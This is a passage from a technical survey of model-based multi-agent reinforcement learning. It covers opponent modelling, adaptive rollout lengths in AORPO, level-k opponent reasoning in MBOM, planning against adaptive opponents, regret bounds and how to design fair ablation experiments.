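The theorem assumes that every agent sees the full state, since the opponent models take it as input. Wang and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in real applications. The theorem also assumes that the other agents choose independently given the state, so it does not cover the two defenders who always shift to the same side. Finally, $\epsilon'_m$ is an error under the current policies, but the training data come from earlier ones. *When to Trust Your Model* gives a similar single-agent bound and warns that it is hard to apply for this reason.

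The bound is numerically very loose. The proof uses a return multiplied by $1 - \gamma$, whose size never exceeds $r_{\max}$. Two such returns can differ by at most $2r_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative once the square bracket exceeds 1. (For the ordinary return, the right-hand side needs a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 when $\gamma = 0.95$.) Even with perfect models and $k = 10$, the policy-change term alone passes 1 when the agents' policy shifts add up to 0.084. Zhang and colleagues note that the data come from the policies of all previous rounds, so the real shift is almost certainly larger.

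The bound is loose partly because its sum of errors keeps rising even after a simulated state has nothing in common with the real one, when further mistakes cannot make it more wrong. The bound also applies each opponent model's worst-state error to every state, and it gives a wrong move by a distant agent the same weight as one by an agent that blocks the learner's path. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how good a policy will be, but it can be used to compare designs, which is how AORPO uses it.

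### A rollout length for each opponent

Before the main loop, Zhang and colleagues collect real experience with a model-free algorithm and use it to train first versions of all the models. Then training repeats the following steps:

1. The agents act in the real environment, and the program records every transition.
2. The dynamics model trains on all the records. It is an ensemble of eight or ten networks, each of which outputs a normal distribution over the next state. At each simulated step the program picks one network at random, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a mistake peculiar to one of them.
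3. One opponent model for each other agent trains on the newest records by maximum likelihood, and the program measures its error on newest records that it held out.
4. The program computes how many steps each opponent model may run.
5. Rollouts start from randomly chosen recorded states. Each opponent model supplies its agent's actions for its permitted number of steps. From then on, the learner sends the simulated state to the real agent and uses the action that comes back.
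6. The policy and its value estimates train on the simulated transitions with MASAC (multi-agent soft actor-critic), a model-free algorithm that learns values for joint actions and rewards policies for keeping some randomness.

Step 4 uses the rule

$$n_j = \Big\lfloor k\,\frac{\min_{j'} \epsilon^{j'}_{\hat\pi}}{\epsilon^j_{\hat\pi}} \Big\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The best-modelled opponent runs for all $k$ steps, and one with twice its error runs for half as many.

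For example, a rollout might have $k = 10$ steps and three opponents whose models have errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. Opponent $j$ contributes $(n_j + 1)\,\epsilon^j_{\hat\pi}$ to the bound instead of $11\,\epsilon^j_{\hat\pi}$, because a query adds no opponent error of its own.

| Opponent | Model error | Modelled steps | Queries | Term if always modelled | Term with AORPO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
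| A | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 5 | 5 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.25 | 2 | 8 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 0.40 | 17 | 13 | 4.40 | 1.90 |

The opponent-error term falls from 4.40 to 1.90, and the learner sends 13 queries instead of the 30 it would need without opponent models. Both values of the error term are above 1, so neither guarantees anything about the return. A sharper calculation shows the gain better. If the dynamics model were perfect, the modelled moves could all match the real agents' moves with probability at least $(0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.75)^{10}$, or about 1%, when models supply every move. With AORPO's rule, this lower bound rises to $0.95^{10} \times 0.90^5 \times 0.75^2$, or about 20%.

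The rule depends only on the relative sizes of the errors, so three equally bad models each run for the full length with no queries. With a single opponent the ratio is always 1, so in a two-agent task AORPO never queries the opponent. Zhang and colleagues let $k$ grow from 1 to between 5 and 10 as the models improve. At the start of training, when $k = 1$, every opponent except the best-modelled one gets a length of zero.

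A more serious problem is how the error used in the rule is measured. For tasks with a fixed set of actions, Zhang and colleagues draw an action from the opponent model and count how often it differs from the recorded one, rather than estimating the theorem's total variation distance. For the robot at the doorway that yields 40% of the time, a perfect model agrees with the record only $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 52\%$ of the time, so its measured error is 0.48 although its true error is zero. Next to an opponent with a measured error of 0.05, this robot would be modelled for only one step out of ten. The learner would query the robot for the other nine, even though it already knows the robot's action distribution exactly.

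### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues measured compounding error by starting a simulated rollout from the first state of a real one and averaging the squared distance between the two sequences of states. The adaptive scheme gave less error than modelling every opponent throughout, and it needed fewer queries than always querying the real agents. They repeated the test in cooperative navigation and in a deception game with opponent models of varying quality, and the adaptive scheme generally reduced the error there too.

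The lower error coincided with better learning in cooperative navigation with three agents. At two rollout lengths, the adaptive scheme matched the performance of always querying the other agents, with fewer interactions among the agents, and avoided the performance drop from modelling all of them. This experiment isolates the use of opponent models most cleanly of all the experiments, because the dynamics model and the learning algorithm stay the same.

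The comparisons with model-free methods cover more tasks. AORPO needed fewer environment steps than MASAC and MADDPG to learn cooperative navigation and a task in which a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, and it reached about the same final reward. In a third task, one agent knows which landmark belongs to whom and has to tell the other two. Efficiency there was measured in interactions among agents, and AORPO again needed fewer, even though the model-free methods also had opponent models. The curves are averages over five random seeds.

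For the competitive tasks, the scores below are the agents' reward minus the adversaries', so adversaries want them low. The "agents" are the side that tries to reach a landmark, deceive an adversary about a landmark or, in predator-prey, escape.

| Task | Adversaries trained with | Agents trained with MASAC | Agents trained with AORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-away | MASAC | −6.68 | −6.28 |
| Keep-away | AORPO | −8.31 | −7.65 |
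| Physical deception | MASAC | 19.64 | 32.49 |
| Physical deception | AORPO | 16.36 | 20.89 |
| Predator-prey | MASAC | −74.93 | −25.69 |
| Predator-prey | AORPO | −47.79 | −45.70 |

AORPO agents beat MASAC agents against the same adversaries in all six comparisons. AORPO adversaries also did better than MASAC adversaries in five of six comparisons. The exception was predator-prey with a MASAC prey, where MASAC predators held the score to −74.93 and AORPO predators only to −47.79. AORPO predators did better against an AORPO prey. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each pairing 30 times but don't report how much the results varied, so small gaps like those in keep-away may mean little.

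Zhang and colleagues also built a version of their method on MADDPG, and it beat plain MADDPG on both sides of every pairing. AORPO also beat the planning method of Krupnik and colleagues on both sides of every pairing, but that result is weaker evidence because Zhang and colleagues had themselves adapted the planning method to collect data and learn online.

These games test only part of AORPO. During rollouts, an agent queried its own teammates and used opponent models for the other team. In keep-away, one agent faces one adversary, so neither side had teammates to query, and the gains came from the learned simulator and the opponent model together, not from the adaptive rollout lengths. The predators, the only side with two teammates to query, had the one bad result.

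Zhang and colleagues also prove that AORPO converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the dynamics model and the opponent models become exact in the limit, so it doesn't cover what happens while they are still wrong.

### Real agents first or models first

AORPO uses the opponent models at the beginning of a rollout and the real agents at the end. According to the bound, the reverse order should be better, because a mistake displaces every state that follows it and a later mistake has fewer states after it. Opponent C from the example has an error of 0.25 and is modelled for two steps out of ten. If the model acts first, the simulated state distribution can be off by 0.25 after the first step and by 0.50 after each of the other nine, which adds up to 4.75. If the real agent acts first, the sum is 0.25 + 0.50, or 0.75.

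Zhang and colleagues tested both orders in the speaker-and-listener task. Putting the real agent first gave lower compounding error on rollouts longer than about 15 steps, and the two orders were nearly equal on shorter ones. But the policy learned faster with the models first, both at $k = 10$, where the total errors were almost the same, and at $k = 20$.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a rollout drifts away from reality anyway, because the dynamics model is imperfect. If the opponent models are used last, both the states and the opponents' moves are unrealistic by the end, and the policy learns nothing useful from them. If the real agents are used last, the learner at least finds out how they would act in those unrealistic states. This explanation is consistent with a gap in the theorem, which assigns an opponent model the same error in every state. The model was trained on real states,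 so it should be most accurate near the start of a rollout, before the drift. The explanation is plausible but untested, and Zhang and colleagues say the question needs a proper study. The task also has only two agents, so the rule for $n_j$ would never have switched to the real agent, and the experiment must have set the switching point in some other way.

Even so, the result weakens the case for choosing the simulator whose rollouts stay closest to reality, since the more accurate rollouts trained the worse policy. Average state error counts every step equally, but some transitions matter much more than others for what a policy learns. Lambert and colleagues had already found that the accuracy of single-agent models often failed to correlate with return. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) likewise reports that a planner can choose the wrong action while conventional prediction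 metrics look acceptable.

### Asking real agents about imaginary situations

AORPO awkwardly requires the real agents to report what they would do in simulated states, which adds the kind of communication that opponent models were supposed to remove.

Zhang and colleagues raise the objection themselves. They reply that a learner that relies only on models will train on more errors and end up with a poor policy, so it will need more samples in the end to perform well. They cite the navigation experiment and the three-agent communication task as evidence.

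This is a reasonable reply to concerns about the burden of querying, although it rests on a few small tasks. It does not address whether the other agents can be queried at all. A queried agent must stop and report how it would act in a situation that has not occurred. Software teammates in a training run can do this, but a rival has no reason to answer honestly, and a human driver cannot answer thousands of such questions. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit in practice, since their competitive agents never query the other team.

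Even where the learner can query the other agents, copying their policies may be better. The simulator runs rollouts in batches of 1,024, so the three opponents of the worked example would have to answer 13,312 queries per batch, each carrying a full simulated state. The policies in these experiments are small networks with 64 units per layer. Sending copies of them would take less data than answering one batch of queries, and would remove the opponent error until the policies next changed. Querying is better only if the other agents will reveal their actions in any state but not their policies. This can happen, for example between companies, but in most settings the learner either has the policies, as in centralised training, or must rely on its models for the whole rollout.

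### Rollouts without queries

A 2022 survey by Wang and colleagues listed AORPO as the only decentralised Dyna-style method that accounted for opponents. AORPO's successors have mostly kept the short branched rollouts but dropped the queries, and they mostly address the growth of errors in other ways.

In *Models as Agents*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) train the models to make predictions that lead to less error later in the rollout. They study teams in which a separate local model predicts each agent's next observation, so an error about one agent affects the predictions about the others at the following step. Their return bound keeps the error of each step separate, whereas Zhang and colleagues take the maximum over all steps, so it shows how one local model's error contributes to later errors in the others. At each simulated step, their method, MAG, tries several random continuations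 under the agents' current policies, estimates how much error each would accumulate, and keeps the first step of the one with the lowest estimate.

With little training data, MAG won more StarCraft battles than MAMBA, the system it extends, on eight maps. On the one map where Wu and colleagues examined the errors, MAG's predictions were slightly worse than MAMBA's for the first two steps and much better over longer rollouts. These errors are weaker evidence than the win rates that a little early error can be worth accepting. They are estimates from the same learned network that MAG uses to choose its predictions, which biases the comparison towards MAG.

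Luo and colleagues instead replace the list of opponents with a single random variable. Their program appends simulated steps to a stretch of recorded ones. But their return bound is the same for short branched rollouts as for full-length ones, so it can't be used to choose a rollout length.

Agents in a network can also limit how many others they need to predict. In *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization for Decentralized Networked Systems* (2022), each agent's model takes in the states of neighbours within a fixed number of links, but no actions except its own. Rollouts have a fixed length and start from the most recent real trajectory. This keeps predictions close to current behaviour without modelling the neighbours' policies. *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) bounds the multi-step prediction error for cars that share information, and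 traces part of that error to information a car cannot get by itself but can receive from others.

A hostile agent won't share information, so the learner has to infer what it is like from the rollout. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trains a program to defend a computer network against attackers whose actions it never sees. An encoder turns the defender's recent observations and actions into a vector that describes the attacker. During imagined rollouts, the program recomputes this vector at every step and feeds it to the policy. But the simulated evidence comes from the same learned model, so an early misjudgement of the attacker could lead to later evidence that seems to confirm it. The experiments are a mild test of this because both attackers follow fixed scripts.

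The system of Deihim and colleagues gives its teammate predictions only to the policy. The policy may therefore prepare for a teammate to go left while the simulated world moves the teammate right. A bound like AORPO's has no term for this kind of disagreement.

A model can sometimes avoid predicting the other agents at all. In a one-step task in *Look Back* (2026), an ordinary world model has to predict what every other agent contributed to the shared reward. A counterfactual model instead uses the contributions the others actually made and predicts only what would have changed if the learner had acted differently. This removes the error about the other agents from a single step, because they chose without seeing the learner's action. In a longer rollout they would react to that action, so their recorded actions would no longer match what they would do.

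## Planning against opponents that adapt

The simplest planners predict the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ once, then search for the learner's best action sequence $\mathbf{a}_i$ given that prediction. This *fixed forecast* has the form $P(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)$, where $s$ is the current state. A *responsive forecast* has the form $P(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s, \mathbf{a}_i)$, so the predicted actions change with the learner's plan.

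*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a planner in a dense enough crowd judges every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops. Suppose ten pedestrians are near a gap and the forecast gives each an independent 10% chance of stepping into it. The gap then stays clear with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and a cautious robot waits. Real pedestrians tend to make room for a robot that starts to move, so its chance of getting through is higher than that. Trautman and Krause found that the individual predictions and their uncertainty had little to do with the freezing, so sharper forecasts of each pedestrian would not prevent it. The later article *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* argues that a robot can avoid freezing by anticipating cooperation, and its planner predicts everyone's paths jointly.

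An opponent model of the form $\hat{\pi}_j(a_j \mid s)$ responds to the learner only through changes in the state. If the learner steps into a gap in front of a modelled pedestrian during a rollout, the state changes and the pedestrian can react. But the pedestrian's policy stays the same however the learner behaves. A goalkeeper who faces the same striker a hundred times will change how it picks a side, and a model fitted to its past choices will be out of date.

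### Simulating the opponent's next improvement

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, use a learned joint-action model to get ahead of such changes. Their method, MBOM, works out in simulation how the opponent would play if it responded well to the learner's current policy:

1. Before the test, the learner trains a policy against opponents from a set of 200. The policy takes a predicted opponent action as an extra input. The recorded games also train the forward model and, by maximum likelihood, a *level-0* opponent model.
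2. During the test, the learner keeps fitting the level-0 model to the actions it observes. The forward model no longer changes.
3. The program tries each action the opponent could take, continues with random opponent actions for $k$ more steps, and simulates the results. The learner's simulated moves come from its own policy, which expects the opponent to follow the level-0 model. The program then picks the opponent action that led to the highest simulated return for the opponent:

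$$a^{o*}_t = \arg\max_{a^o_t}\ \max_{a^o_{t+1}, \dots, a^o_{t+k}}\ \sum_{j=0}^{k} \gamma^j r^o_{t+j}.$$

4. Fine-tuning the level-0 model on these best responses gives a level-1 model. The program then repeats step 3 with a learner that expects level 1, which gives level 2, and so on.

The forward model must take the opponent's actions as input, because the learner simulates moves that the opponent has not yet made. The simulation also requires the opponent's reward $r^o$. The learner can compute this from its own reward in zero-sum and fully cooperative games, and in other games Yu and colleagues assume that the learner can observe it during the first step. With a longer horizon $k$, the learner can judge each response better, but the computation grows exponentially with $k$ and the forward model's errors compound. Yu and colleagues used horizons of one to five steps.

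### Weighing the levels

The learner does not know how far ahead its opponent is thinking, so MBOM mixes the levels. After each observed action $a^o$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from level $m$:

$$p(m \mid a^o) = \frac{\tilde{\pi}_m(a^o \mid s)\, p(m)}{\sum_i \tilde{\pi}_i(a^o \mid s)\, p(i)},$$

where $\tilde{\pi}_m$ is the level-$m$ model and $p(m)$ its weight beforehand.

Suppose that an opponent at Rock-Paper-Scissors has mostly played Rock. Level 0 predicts Rock again, so the learner would play Paper. The opponent's best response to Paper is Scissors, so level 1 predicts Scissors. The learner would answer Scissors with Rock, so level 2 predicts Paper. Suppose also that each level assigns a probability of 0.8 to the move it predicts and 0.1 to each of the other two. The opponent now plays Scissors.

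| Level | Favourite move | Weight before | Probability given to Scissors | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0.161 |
| 1 | Scissors | 0.300 | 0.8 | 0.774 |
| 2 | Paper | 0.200 | 0.1 | 0.065 |

The weight of level 1 is now $0.3 \times 0.8 / 0.31 \approx 0.77$. Before the update, the mixture gave Rock a probability of 45%, and the learner's best reply was Paper, with an expected reward of 0.14 per round. Afterwards, it gives Scissors a probability of 64%, and the best reply is Rock, with an expected reward of 0.50. MBOM changes its weights more slowly because it averages the probabilities over the last ten actions, with more weight on recent ones.

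Yu and colleagues prove that the weights approach the correct values as the learner observes more actions, provided the opponent plays at one of the levels. Ganzfried's example of the three candidate strategies shows that Bayes' rule can settle on one candidate even when none is right, although MBOM's ten-action memory keeps it from settling permanently on one level. Yu and colleagues also state that weighting each level by its probability is optimal for distribution distances in general. This is true of squared distance, but with two levels and total variation distance, the learner would do better to put all its weight on the likelier level.

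### How error builds up with level

Each level starts from the one below, so it inherits its mistakes. Let $\hat{V}_m$ be the value that the learner predicts when it uses level $m$, and $V$ the true value. Write $\delta_0 = |\hat{V}_0 - V|$ for the error of level 0 and $\delta_m = |\hat{V}_m - \hat{V}_{m-1}|$ for the gap between neighbouring levels. The error of level $m$ is then at most $\delta_0 + \dots + \delta_m$, and a mixture with weights $\alpha_m$ has an error of at most

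$$\sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \delta_m \sum_{i=m}^{M-1} \alpha_i.$$

The inner sum is the total weight on level $m$ and everything above it. Take $\delta_0 = 0.20$, $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.10$ and the final weights from the example. The bound is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.839 + 0.10 \times 0.065 \approx 0.29.$$

It would be 0.20 with all the weight on level 0 and 0.40 with all the weight on level 2. Yu and colleagues bound each gap by the difference between neighbouring levels' predictions of the next state, multiplied by $\gamma K/(1-\gamma)$, where $K$ limits how steeply the value changes from state to state. In most of their tasks $\gamma = 0.99$, so $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$, and the bound can allow large errors in value even when the predictions differ only slightly.

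The bound is therefore always lowest for level 0, even when the opponent no longer plays at that level. If the opponent plays at level 1 and the forward model is perfect, level 1 has no error, but the bound on its error is still the error of level 0 plus the gap between the two levels. The bound explains why adding levels is risky, but it can't be used to choose how many. In the experiments, two, three and four levels did about equally well.

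### How well MBOM adapts

Yu and colleagues tested MBOM mainly on two zero-sum tasks. In the Triangle Game, the agent and its opponent move among three landmarks, and the agent's best landmark always depends on where the opponent is. In One-on-One, a football exercise, the agent is the goalkeeper and the opponent is the shooter. Each test lasted 100 episodes against one of three kinds of opponent. A *fixed* opponent kept the same policy. A *naive learner* continued training with PPO during the test. A *reasoning learner* also predicted the agent's actions and adjusted its own in response.

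The baselines were plain PPO and three methods designed for opponents that learn. LOLA-DiCE accounts for the opponent's next learning step, Meta-PG trains a policy to adapt in a few updates, and Meta-MAPG combines the two ideas. The table shows averages over the test opponents, with five random seeds.

| Method | Triangle: fixed | Triangle: naive | Triangle: reasoning | Saves: fixed | Saves: naive | Saves: reasoning |
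|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA-DiCE | −22.5 | −20.5 | −21.6 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| PPO | −13.3 | −18.4 | −20.5 | 41% | 22% | 26% |
| Meta-PG | −3.8 | −6.7 | −8.4 | 42% | 35% | 28% |
| Meta-MAPG | −2.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 | 44% | 37% | 31% |
| MBOM | −1.2 | −1.7 | −2.8 | 60% | 51% | 64% |

MBOM was best in every column, and its lead over Meta-MAPG in the Triangle Game was much larger against opponents that learned. It also did well as prey against three learning predators and slightly outperformed PPO in a cooperative coin-collecting game.

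In ablations, MBOM with level 0 alone, which is ordinary action prediction, did about as well as the full method against fixed opponents but clearly worse against learning ones. Adding higher levels fine-tuned on random actions instead of best responses still worked better than using level 0 alone, so some of the benefit comes from having several different candidates. Using simulated best responses gave some further improvement against reasoning learners. Mixing the levels with equal weights gave middling results.

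It is less clear that each level in MBOM represents the kind of opponent it was built to model. The weights often did not settle on the expected level, which is level 0 against a fixed opponent and level 1 against a reasoning learner. Yu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the level-0 model and the forward model. The test opponents were also not very different from the training opponents. For the fixed and naive types, both sets were made up of different snapshots from the same ten PPO runs. When there are several opponents, MBOM treats them as one joint player, which assumes that they cooperate fully and makes the search for best responses computationally demanding.

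### Who moves first in the plan

A responsive forecast can fail in the opposite way to a fixed one. Krupnik, Mordatch and Tamar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Generative Models*, train a network to generate a whole segment of play at once, which avoids feeding each prediction into the next. A short code $z_x$ stands for the strategy of agent $x$ over the segment and $z_y$ for that of agent $y$. In a competitive task the planner solves

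$$\max_{z_x} \min_{z_y}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(x_t, y_t)\Big],$$

which means that $x$ picks the strategy with the best worst case. In a cooperative task, $\min$ becomes $\max$.

Krupnik and colleagues show that the obvious way to build such a model, generating $x$'s path first and then $y$'s path given $x$'s, misleads a planner. For example, when $x$ tries to enter a tunnel that $y$ can block, the planner chooses a path for $x$ that ends inside the tunnel. The model then generates $y$'s reaction to an $x$ that is already inside, so $y$ can never block the entrance in simulation.

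One solution is to generate both agents' paths together from both codes, with an extra training term that ties $z_x$ to $x$'s actions and $z_y$ to $y$'s. Changing $z_y$ should then change what $y$ does without changing what $x$ does. In a simulation of two robot arms at a table, a planner using this model scored −0.72 on a shared task of pushing an object off the edge, against −1.79 for MADDPG, after 650,000 steps of training data that MADDPG itself had collected. After 3.3 million steps the gap was small (−0.68 against −0.79). When one arm had to push the object off and the other had to keep it on, the planner scored −3.03 as the pusher and MADDPG −6.43, with standard deviations of 3.5 to 4 over 20 episodes. With a model trained only on data from the cooperative task, the planner scored −5.52, but that lead over MADDPG is too small to mean much. The model can be reused in this way because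 a joint model of behaviour does not depend on whose reward the planner maximises.

This planner guards against the worst the opponent could do within the range of behaviour in the data, rather than predicting what the opponent will probably do. As a result, it will pass up gains against a weak opponent.

### Search with a predicted opponent

OMIS (*Opponent Modeling with In-context Search*; Jing, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to predict the particular opponent it faces. It first trains a best response to each of ten opponent policies and records the games. A Transformer then learns from these records to predict the best response's action, the opponent's action and the expected return. Its input includes some of the opponent's earlier play, so it can adapt to a new opponent without any change to its weights.

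Before each real move, the program simulates every legal action several times for a few steps. The Transformer predicts both sides' moves and estimates the value of the final state. The program adds each simulated step to the Transformer's input, so the predicted opponent can respond to the simulated plan. The program then plays the action with the highest average estimated return. If the absolute value of that estimate is below a threshold, it instead follows the trained policy without search. Without this fallback, scores dropped clearly in two of the three test games.

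In a predator-prey game, level-based foraging and the cooking game Overcooked, OMIS had a higher average reward than every other method, including MBOM. In the main experiments, OMIS simulated each game using its true rules. With a learned forward model, it lost some of its advantage, but search still improved on the trained policy. The opponents switched between fixed policies every 20 episodes, so the comparison did not include the learning opponents that MBOM was designed for. Jing and colleagues expect OMIS to struggle against those.

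The opponent predictions were right 60% of the time in predator-prey, 63% in foraging and 80% in Overcooked for opponents from the training set, and 46%, 56% and 64% for new opponents. Search still helped, which fits the earlier finding that more accurate predictions do not always lead to higher return. A rival method that searched with a scripted opponent model sometimes did worse than the same trained policy without search.

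Jing and colleagues prove that search never lowers the expected return, but the guarantee concerns the opponent that the Transformer recognises. In the theory, the Transformer treats a new opponent as the most similar one from training, so the guarantee applies to play against that training opponent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues point out that OMIS also needs to see the opponents' actions while it plays, which rules out many settings with hidden information.

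### Look-ahead without a forecast

When cards are hidden, a planner cannot search from a single known state. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, give the example of a poker player holding two kings. If the player simulates only deals with that hand, the simulated opponent will learn to play as if it knew about the kings. The search therefore has to cover every hand that the player could hold from the opponent's point of view.

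Large games have too many possible private situations, such as hands of cards, to search them all. LAMIR learns a joint-action model and a way to group similar private situations, so that each publicly visible situation contains at most $L$ groups per player. At each move, it builds a small game tree from the learned model and approximately solves it for an equilibrium. NashDreamer also aims for equilibrium but uses its model during training rather than during play.

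In games small enough for exploitability to be measured, LAMIR's strategies were less exploitable than those of the model-free RNaD, provided that $L$ was large enough. In Goofspiel with 10, 13 and 15 cards, LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of its matches against RNaD, depending on the game and the grouping rule. At some decisions in these games, more than $10^{18}$ hidden states are possible. LAMIR assumes a game without chance events, so it would have to be extended to play poker. Its convergence guarantee also does not hold in games such as Battleship, where the grouping can make a player forget something it knew.

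An equilibrium strategy does not require predicting what a particular opponent will do, and no opponent can exploit it by adapting, but it is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

### Anticipating how an opponent learns

MBOM predicts where a learning opponent will end up. Another approach is to predict the learning step itself and choose actions that steer it. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), from 2018, has the learner improve

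$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two policies' parameters, $V_1$ and $V_2$ their returns, and $\eta$ the opponent's step size. The learner thus optimises against the opponent as it will be after one update, and takes into account that its own behaviour affects that update.

To compute this, the learner has to know what the opponent is trying to maximise and which learning rule it follows, and needs a model of the opponent's policy that is good enough to differentiate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, add that the assumption about the learning rule becomes inconsistent when the opponent also anticipates learning, because the opponent then no longer follows the simple rule. In Yu and colleagues' tests, LOLA-DiCE usually performed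 worse than plain PPO, which they attribute to gradient estimates that did not distinguish well between diverse opponents.

An agent can also estimate its opponent's learning rule from data. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (Davies, Tian and Wang, 2020) proposes LeMOL, which feeds a summary of each finished episode to a recurrent network. The network keeps a running description of the opponent and learns to predict its actions as they change over training. LeMOL needs no formula for the learning rule, but it has to observe the opponent's actions throughout. Over 15 runs of keep-away, its predictions were more accurate and steadier than those of a version that ignored the opponent's learning. Without access to the opponent's policy, LeMOL did about as well as MADDPG with centralised training. The same system played poorly and unstably with an untrained opponent model.

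### Limits on any learner

How well could an ideal learner do against an opponent that changes? Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, compare the learner with the best single policy it could have used throughout, given what the opponent did. After $K$ episodes the *regret* is

$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^{\mu \times \nu_k} - V^{\mu_k \times \nu_k}\big),$$

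where $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ are the learner's and the opponent's policies in episode $k$. Take an opponent at Rock-Paper-Scissors that plays Rock for the first half of the games and Paper for the rest. Always playing Paper would have won every game in the first half and drawn the others, for a total of $K/2$. An equilibrium player averages zero, so its regret is $K/2$.

In a game with one state, standard algorithms keep the average regret per round close to zero in the long run. Liu and colleagues prove that this fails in games with many steps if the learner sees only the opponent's actions. It fails even against a single opponent with a fixed policy, if that policy can depend on the whole history of the episode. In their construction, the opponent's moves determine the next state every second step, so the opponent can imitate an environment with a hidden state. Such environments are known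 to be hard to learn. The regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is then of order $\min(K, 2^H)$. With 20 steps, it can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about a million episodes. An opponent that picks at random from $H$ memoryless policies each episode causes nearly as much regret.

If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the regret against the best memoryless policy grows only as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. The algorithm estimates a joint-action model from counts and, after each episode, combines it with the revealed policy to estimate what every candidate policy would have earned. The learner can evaluate policies it never tried because it represents the game's rules separately from the opponent's policy, which is the clearest argument for using a joint-action model. However, evaluating every candidate takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues show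 that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret, even when the game is known and the opponent's policies come from a small known set.

These are worst cases, and real opponents are usually more regular. Regret has a deeper problem when the opponent reacts to the learner, because it holds the opponent's past policies fixed while evaluating a different learner. Consider 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that copies the learner's previous move. Mutual cooperation pays 3 per round, mutual defection pays 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. A learner that always cooperates earns 300. Against the recorded moves, defection would have earned 500, so the regret is 200. But if the learner had defected throughout, the opponent would have copied it, for a total of $5 + 99 \times 1 = 104$.

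*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) therefore uses *policy regret*, which compares what the learner earned with what another policy would have earned if the opponent had responded to that policy. Against an opponent with unlimited memory, no learner can avoid policy regret that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, because the opponent can keep penalizing the learner for its first policy. An opponent that responds only to the current policy, always by the same rule, is still too hard in general because the learner may have to try every policy. With 2 actions, 10 states and 5 steps, there are $2^{50}$ policies. Low policy regret becomes possible when the opponent is also *consistent*, meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies. A learned model of how an opponent adapts relies on some such regularity, since otherwise it could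 not use past responses to predict the next one.

### Exploiting a forecast

In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, Rock was the best response to the updated mixture and earns 0.50 per round if the forecast is right. If the opponent has already switched to Paper, Rock loses 1. Its expected payoff is therefore positive only if the forecast is right more than about two-thirds of the time. The learner can hedge by following the forecast in one round out of five and playing at random otherwise. This caps the expected loss at 0.2 per round but also cuts the gain to 0.1, so the forecast must be just as reliable as before for the learner to come out ahead.

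The benefit of exploiting a learned opponent model depends on the opponent. Exploitation worked well in Ganzfried's poker test, where the opponents never changed strategy, but an opponent that detects it is losing has a strong incentive to change.

A forecast can also be deliberately overoptimistic. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a negotiating agent that uses a language model to imitate the other party, based on the record of earlier rounds. When the model is uncertain, it tends to predict responses that favour the agent. This will lead the planner towards untested offers, which are risky but also provide information.

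Weis and colleagues tested whether an opponent can exploit an agent that adapts. They trained an agent on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against many simple strategies until it could recognise an opponent within an episode and switch to the best response. Then they froze it and trained a second agent against it alone. The second agent learned to extort the first by making cooperation the first agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the reward. The first agent's ability to adapt had therefore made it exploitable. When two such extorting agents trained against each other, however, both moved towards cooperation. That outcome depends on both players having something to gain from cooperating, which they do not in a zero-sum game.

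Neither Yu and colleagues nor Jing and colleagues ran this test. The learning opponents in the MBOM experiments had 100 episodes to adapt, far fewer than an attacker could use if it trained against the finished agent, as Holeček and Lisý's attackers did in Goofspiel and Battleship.

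## Experiments that compare agents with and without opponent models

Many papers on opponent modelling compare a complete new system with complete older ones. The new system may win because of its opponent model, or because it has a better network, more training updates or more careful tuning. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to remove the opponent model and keep everything else the same.

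### What a fair test needs

The agents with and without an opponent model should use the same learning algorithm and the same amounts of real experience and computation. Experience includes anything other agents supply on request, such as answers to AORPO's queries. The experiment should report both prediction error and return, because either can improve without the other. An opponent model can raise return even when its predictions are poor, for example by giving the network an extra training signal.

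The result of removing a component also depends on how it is removed. *MAWAM* (2026) describes cooperating robots whose control network also predicts future video. The network's input includes tokens that stand for the future view. Deleting those tokens from the trained network cut success on a delivery task from 95% to 0%. Retraining the network with the tokens but without the video-prediction signal reduced success less, from 78% to 47% on a food-placing task and from 100% to 94% on a camera task. A network that has learned to rely on an input will often fail without it, even if it could have learned the task some other way. Deleting a component after training therefore shows how much the network relies on it, but measuring how much it contributed requires retraining.

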